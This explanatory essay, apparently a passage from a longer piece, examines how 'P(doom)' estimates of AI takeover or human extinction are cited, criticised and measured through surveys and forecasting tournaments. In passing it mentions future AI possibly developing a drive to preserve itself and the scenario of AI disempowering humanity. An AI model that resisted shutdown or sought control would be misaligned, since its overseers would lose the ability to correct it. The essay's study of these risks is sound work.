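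Roman Yampolskiy's row is more directly circular, because its 99.999999% comes from the post that linked to the PauseAI list. The rest of the post is "I am at 99.999999%", which reads more like an entry in a ranking than the result of a calculation. His range, 99.9% to 99.999999%, is also wider than it looks. Humanity's chance of escaping is one in 1,000 at the low end and one in 100 million at the high end, a difference of a factor of 100,000. Even the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that 99.999% would be "an insane degree of confidence".

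Shendruk's September 2026 newsletter has a table of estimates from five people: Altman at >0%, Amodei at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, Hendrycks at >80% and Yudkowsky at >95%. All five match an earlier version of Wikipedia's table, but by December Musk's row had changed to 10–20%. A reader who compares the two tables will find a mismatch and be unable to tell which figure is right. Anyone citing Wikipedia's table should link to a dated version from the article's revision history.

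### A model citation

Citing the person is usually better than citing the table. Christiano's interview with Patel contains all seven parts of a complete citation.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen and not for the OpenAI board on which he sits |
| Date | 16 November 2026 |
| Wording | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" |
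| Outcome | AI taking over or disempowering humanity |
| Horizon | One year, to November 2027 |
| Condition | None stated for this figure; significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions |
| Original statement | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel, first section of the transcript |

The exact wording matters because Christiano was choosing between two round numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him in full, but the headline makes the estimate sound more precise than it was. It also identifies him by his OpenAI role, although the article goes on to say that he wasn't speaking for the board. Written out, the citation takes two sentences:

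> In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November 2026, Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

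## Whether a single number is worth using

The criticism passage in Wikipedia's article attributes to academics and news coverage the view that P(doom) is unhelpful, but it cites only one newspaper article and one forum post, which is too little support for such a broad attribution. The view is common, though, and several critics argued against the number at greater length after Hubinger's post in September 2026.

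### Ambiguity and group loyalty

People who exchange P(doom) figures may not notice that they have different outcomes, periods and conditions in mind. A listener is more likely to think they have understood "40%" than "I'm worried about AI", which they know is vague and can ask about.

A definition helps only if it is clear. Surveys often ask about extinction or something similarly bad, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similar to extinction. Benthall also points out that risk analysts can break a risk into the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. A P(doom) combines the hazard and the vulnerability into one number, as it does the four probabilities in Growiec and Prettner's model.

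The usual reply is that a speaker can add a sentence explaining what they mean. They can, but journalists and other writers often leave it out, as happened in the coverage of Hubinger's figure.

Critics also say that the number has become a sign of group membership. A high figure can mark someone as part of the community that worries about AI, and a low one as an opponent of it. This gives people a reason to choose a figure that suits their friends and to ignore anyone whose figure is far from their own. The table doesn't show how often this happens.

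Liron Shapira, who asks guests on *Doom Debates* for their P(doom), offers a good partial defense of using a single number. He concedes that the question would be pointless if everyone's figure were between 10% and 90%, because little depends on whether the right answer is 30% or 70%. But he says that more than a third of his guests put the probability outside that range. When Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Shapira thinks this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. Even so, he estimates that an answer may carry only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

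This is a convincing defence of P(doom) as an opening question, but a weaker one of a table, where nobody asks the follow-up. If an answer carries only about one bit of information, the difference between 10% in one row and 15% in another means very little.

### A risk that people can change

A P(doom) sounds like a forecast of something beyond anyone's control, such as the weather, although the risk from AI depends on what companies and governments do. Suppose someone puts the risk at 40% if development continues as it is and at 5% under an international treaty, and thinks a treaty has a 30% chance. Their P(doom) is

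0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%.

The 29.5% figure doesn't show the 35-point difference a treaty would make. Someone who thought the risk was 29.5% with or without a treaty would give the same figure but have no reason to want a treaty.

Defenders reply that people can sensibly estimate the probability of events they influence, because most individuals can barely change the odds and their estimate would be almost the same whatever they did. This argument works for private citizens, but not for governments, large numbers of people acting together, or Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose figures in the table are partly forecasts of their own companies' conduct.

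The table lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at ">95%", but he advises against using the term "P(doom)". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. This turns the conversation towards action, but it leaves open whose policy is meant, and few policies would remove the risk completely. Anyone who answers has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which requires a probability. It would be simpler to ask for two probabilities, one assuming that development continues at full speed and one assuming that governments slow it down.

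### The lack of data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful. But governments have to set priorities, and they don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion. Shendruk quotes their view that forecasters have no special knowledge or models to make their hunches better than anyone else's, and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, readers rely on the speaker's reputation because the estimates have no reliable method behind them.

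In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate. Gold contrasts Hubinger's position with that of epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold wants people at AI companies to keep warning about the dangers without giving probabilities.

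Gold also complains that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. This is a weaker point, because experience hasn't produced agreement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have both worked on neural networks for decades, yet the table lists ">50%" for Hinton (his independent impression) and "<0.01%" for LeCun. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hinton as telling the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

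Past events offer some data, but not enough to settle the matter. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI in some respect. The probability of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference that depends on how one chooses and combines the classes. The exercise still has some value, since most of the classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. It also produced much higher figures, from 5% to 60%, for AI gaining control of the resources that humans now control.

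The best argument for using numbers despite the lack of data is that people who avoid them still rely on estimates. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous enough to regulate, or too safe to bother with, has some rough level of risk in mind. Calling the risk "possible" could mean one in a million or one in three, while stating a number gives other people a specific estimate to dispute. Grey and Segerie accept that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom, but argue that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities.

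This reply shows that a number describes a belief more clearly than an adjective does, but not that the belief is right.

### Attention and decisions

Harford mainly objects that exchanging P(doom) figures doesn't help anyone decide what to do. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate forecast can miss the important question. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never seriously asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so the company would have made the wrong machines even if their forecast had been perfect.

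Attention is also limited, and Harford worries that AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Shendruk worries more about the harm that AI already does, and cites the AI Incident Database, which has recorded more than 1,600 cases of actual or near harm, including deepfake scams and a child struck by a self-driving car. Both are right that attention to one danger can displace attention to another. That is a reason to divide attention carefully, but it doesn't bear on whether the probability of extinction is high.

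A rough figure can help people decide whether to take the risk seriously at all. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is more than a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity might not survive. Growiec and Prettner's economic model has an even lower threshold in its baseline case. Such arguments work only if the probability is more than negligible, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could justify unlimited spending. Whether the risk is closer to 1% or to one in a billion therefore matters much more than whether it is 10% or 20%. But knowing that the risk exceeds the threshold isn't enough to determine which precautions a government should take.

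The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the risk seriously without settling on a figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think about the question. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

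That figure is 0.001 multiplied by a world population of a little over eight billion, so Gowers must mean 0.1 percentage points. If mathematicians instead reduced an existing 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000. The first calculation depends only on the change in risk, not on P(doom) itself, and the same is true of most practical decisions. A funder or a government needs to know how far a measure would lower the risk, which the table doesn't list for anyone.

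Gowers also sorts arguments into layers, starting with the objections that come to mind first, then the standard replies to them, then the replies to those. He admits that until recently his own objections were all in the first layer. When he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was roughly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. Two people may both say 1%, one because of a first-layer objection and the other after working through several rounds of replies. The second person's figure deserves more weight, but a reader can't tell the two figures apart without knowing the reasoning behind them.

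### Surveys and organised forecasts

A survey or forecasting tournament avoids some of the table's problems, because the organisers choose the participants and ask them a defined question. Wikipedia's introduction quotes the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022, and the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) is new in 2026.

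| Exercise | Forecasters | Outcome and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Specialists in existential risk | Extinction by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AIRO | AI systems | Death of about a tenth of the world's population by 2050 | Under 5% |

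AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, but only 655 of them answered the question behind Wikipedia's figures. The organisers randomly gave each person one of three wordings of the extinction question, and these 655 got the one with a 100-year limit.

Five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54% would have the same mean and median as the survey, although four of them are 10% or less. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent because the mean gives more weight to the most alarmed. Anyone who cites only one should say which it is.

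The other two wordings expose a problem with all such figures: they can change with the wording of the question. Without the time limit, the median was still 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause of the same outcome, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. But losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. With 1,321 people answering one question and 661 the other, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how researchers asked.

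The survey is also three years old. In 2022, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047, but the median answers on extinction didn't change. Perhaps the respondents thought the date made no difference to the danger, or perhaps they hadn't connected the two.

Several researchers complained that the survey was biased towards alarm, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting that some questions told people to assume that somebody will eventually build machines better than humans at everything. One question about the long-run effects of AI did tell people to assume this, but the three extinction questions did not. The question with the assumption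 had a lower mean, 9%, for extremely bad outcomes.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

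Bias in who answered is harder to rule out. Only 15% of the invited researchers took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply, and noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. To limit bias, the organisers kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50, and they found no sign of a large distortion when they checked. This addresses some of the concern about who replied, but not the omission of the ethics conferences.

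Self-selected audiences can give far more extreme estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The paper suggests self-selection as one likely reason for the high figure, along with a change in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI. Wikipedia's table has a similar problem, since people with strong views about AI risk are more likely to state a figure in public.

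The Forecasting Research Institute's Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists in various risks and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants discussed the questions in groups and tried to persuade one another. Shendruk reports that the highest group median for extinction caused by AI was 4.75%, from generalists in existential risk, but that individual answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% appears in *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, but that is an unsigned wiki page whose table lists the AI Impacts survey twice as if it were two surveys, so the institute's own report is a better source to cite for the number.

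The specialists' median was about 12 times the superforecasters'. Although the tournament fixed the outcome and the deadline, readers still have to choose which group to trust. One could trust the superforecasters because of their record, but that record comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to 2100. The specialists know the subject better, but they often chose their field because they were already worried.

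*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the reasons behind the numbers without asking for probabilities. The 111 respondents, most of them academic researchers, rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

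Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so this difference doesn't show that learning the term changes minds. Familiarity with another safety concept correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation. When Field gave respondents a short text to read, their views barely changed.

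The sample was also small. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. But Field asked a better question than "what's your P(doom)?", because other people can test or argue with an answer such as "we can always turn it off".

AIRO, a project Harford describes, deals with the lack of feedback. It involves Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill a tenth of the world's population. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, so the forecasters will build up a track record. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, compared with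 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause.

AIRO's figures conflict with Hubinger's. Human extinction by 2036 would also count as the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, so anyone who accepts AIRO's "under 5%" has to reject Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade". If AI causes many more billion-pound losses than AIRO forecast, that will be a reason to doubt its figures for larger disasters too. Accurate forecasts of the smaller losses would be weaker evidence that those figures are right, because an AI takeover might come without a series of lesser disasters before it. AIRO measures deaths and financial losses, so it could miss a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control.
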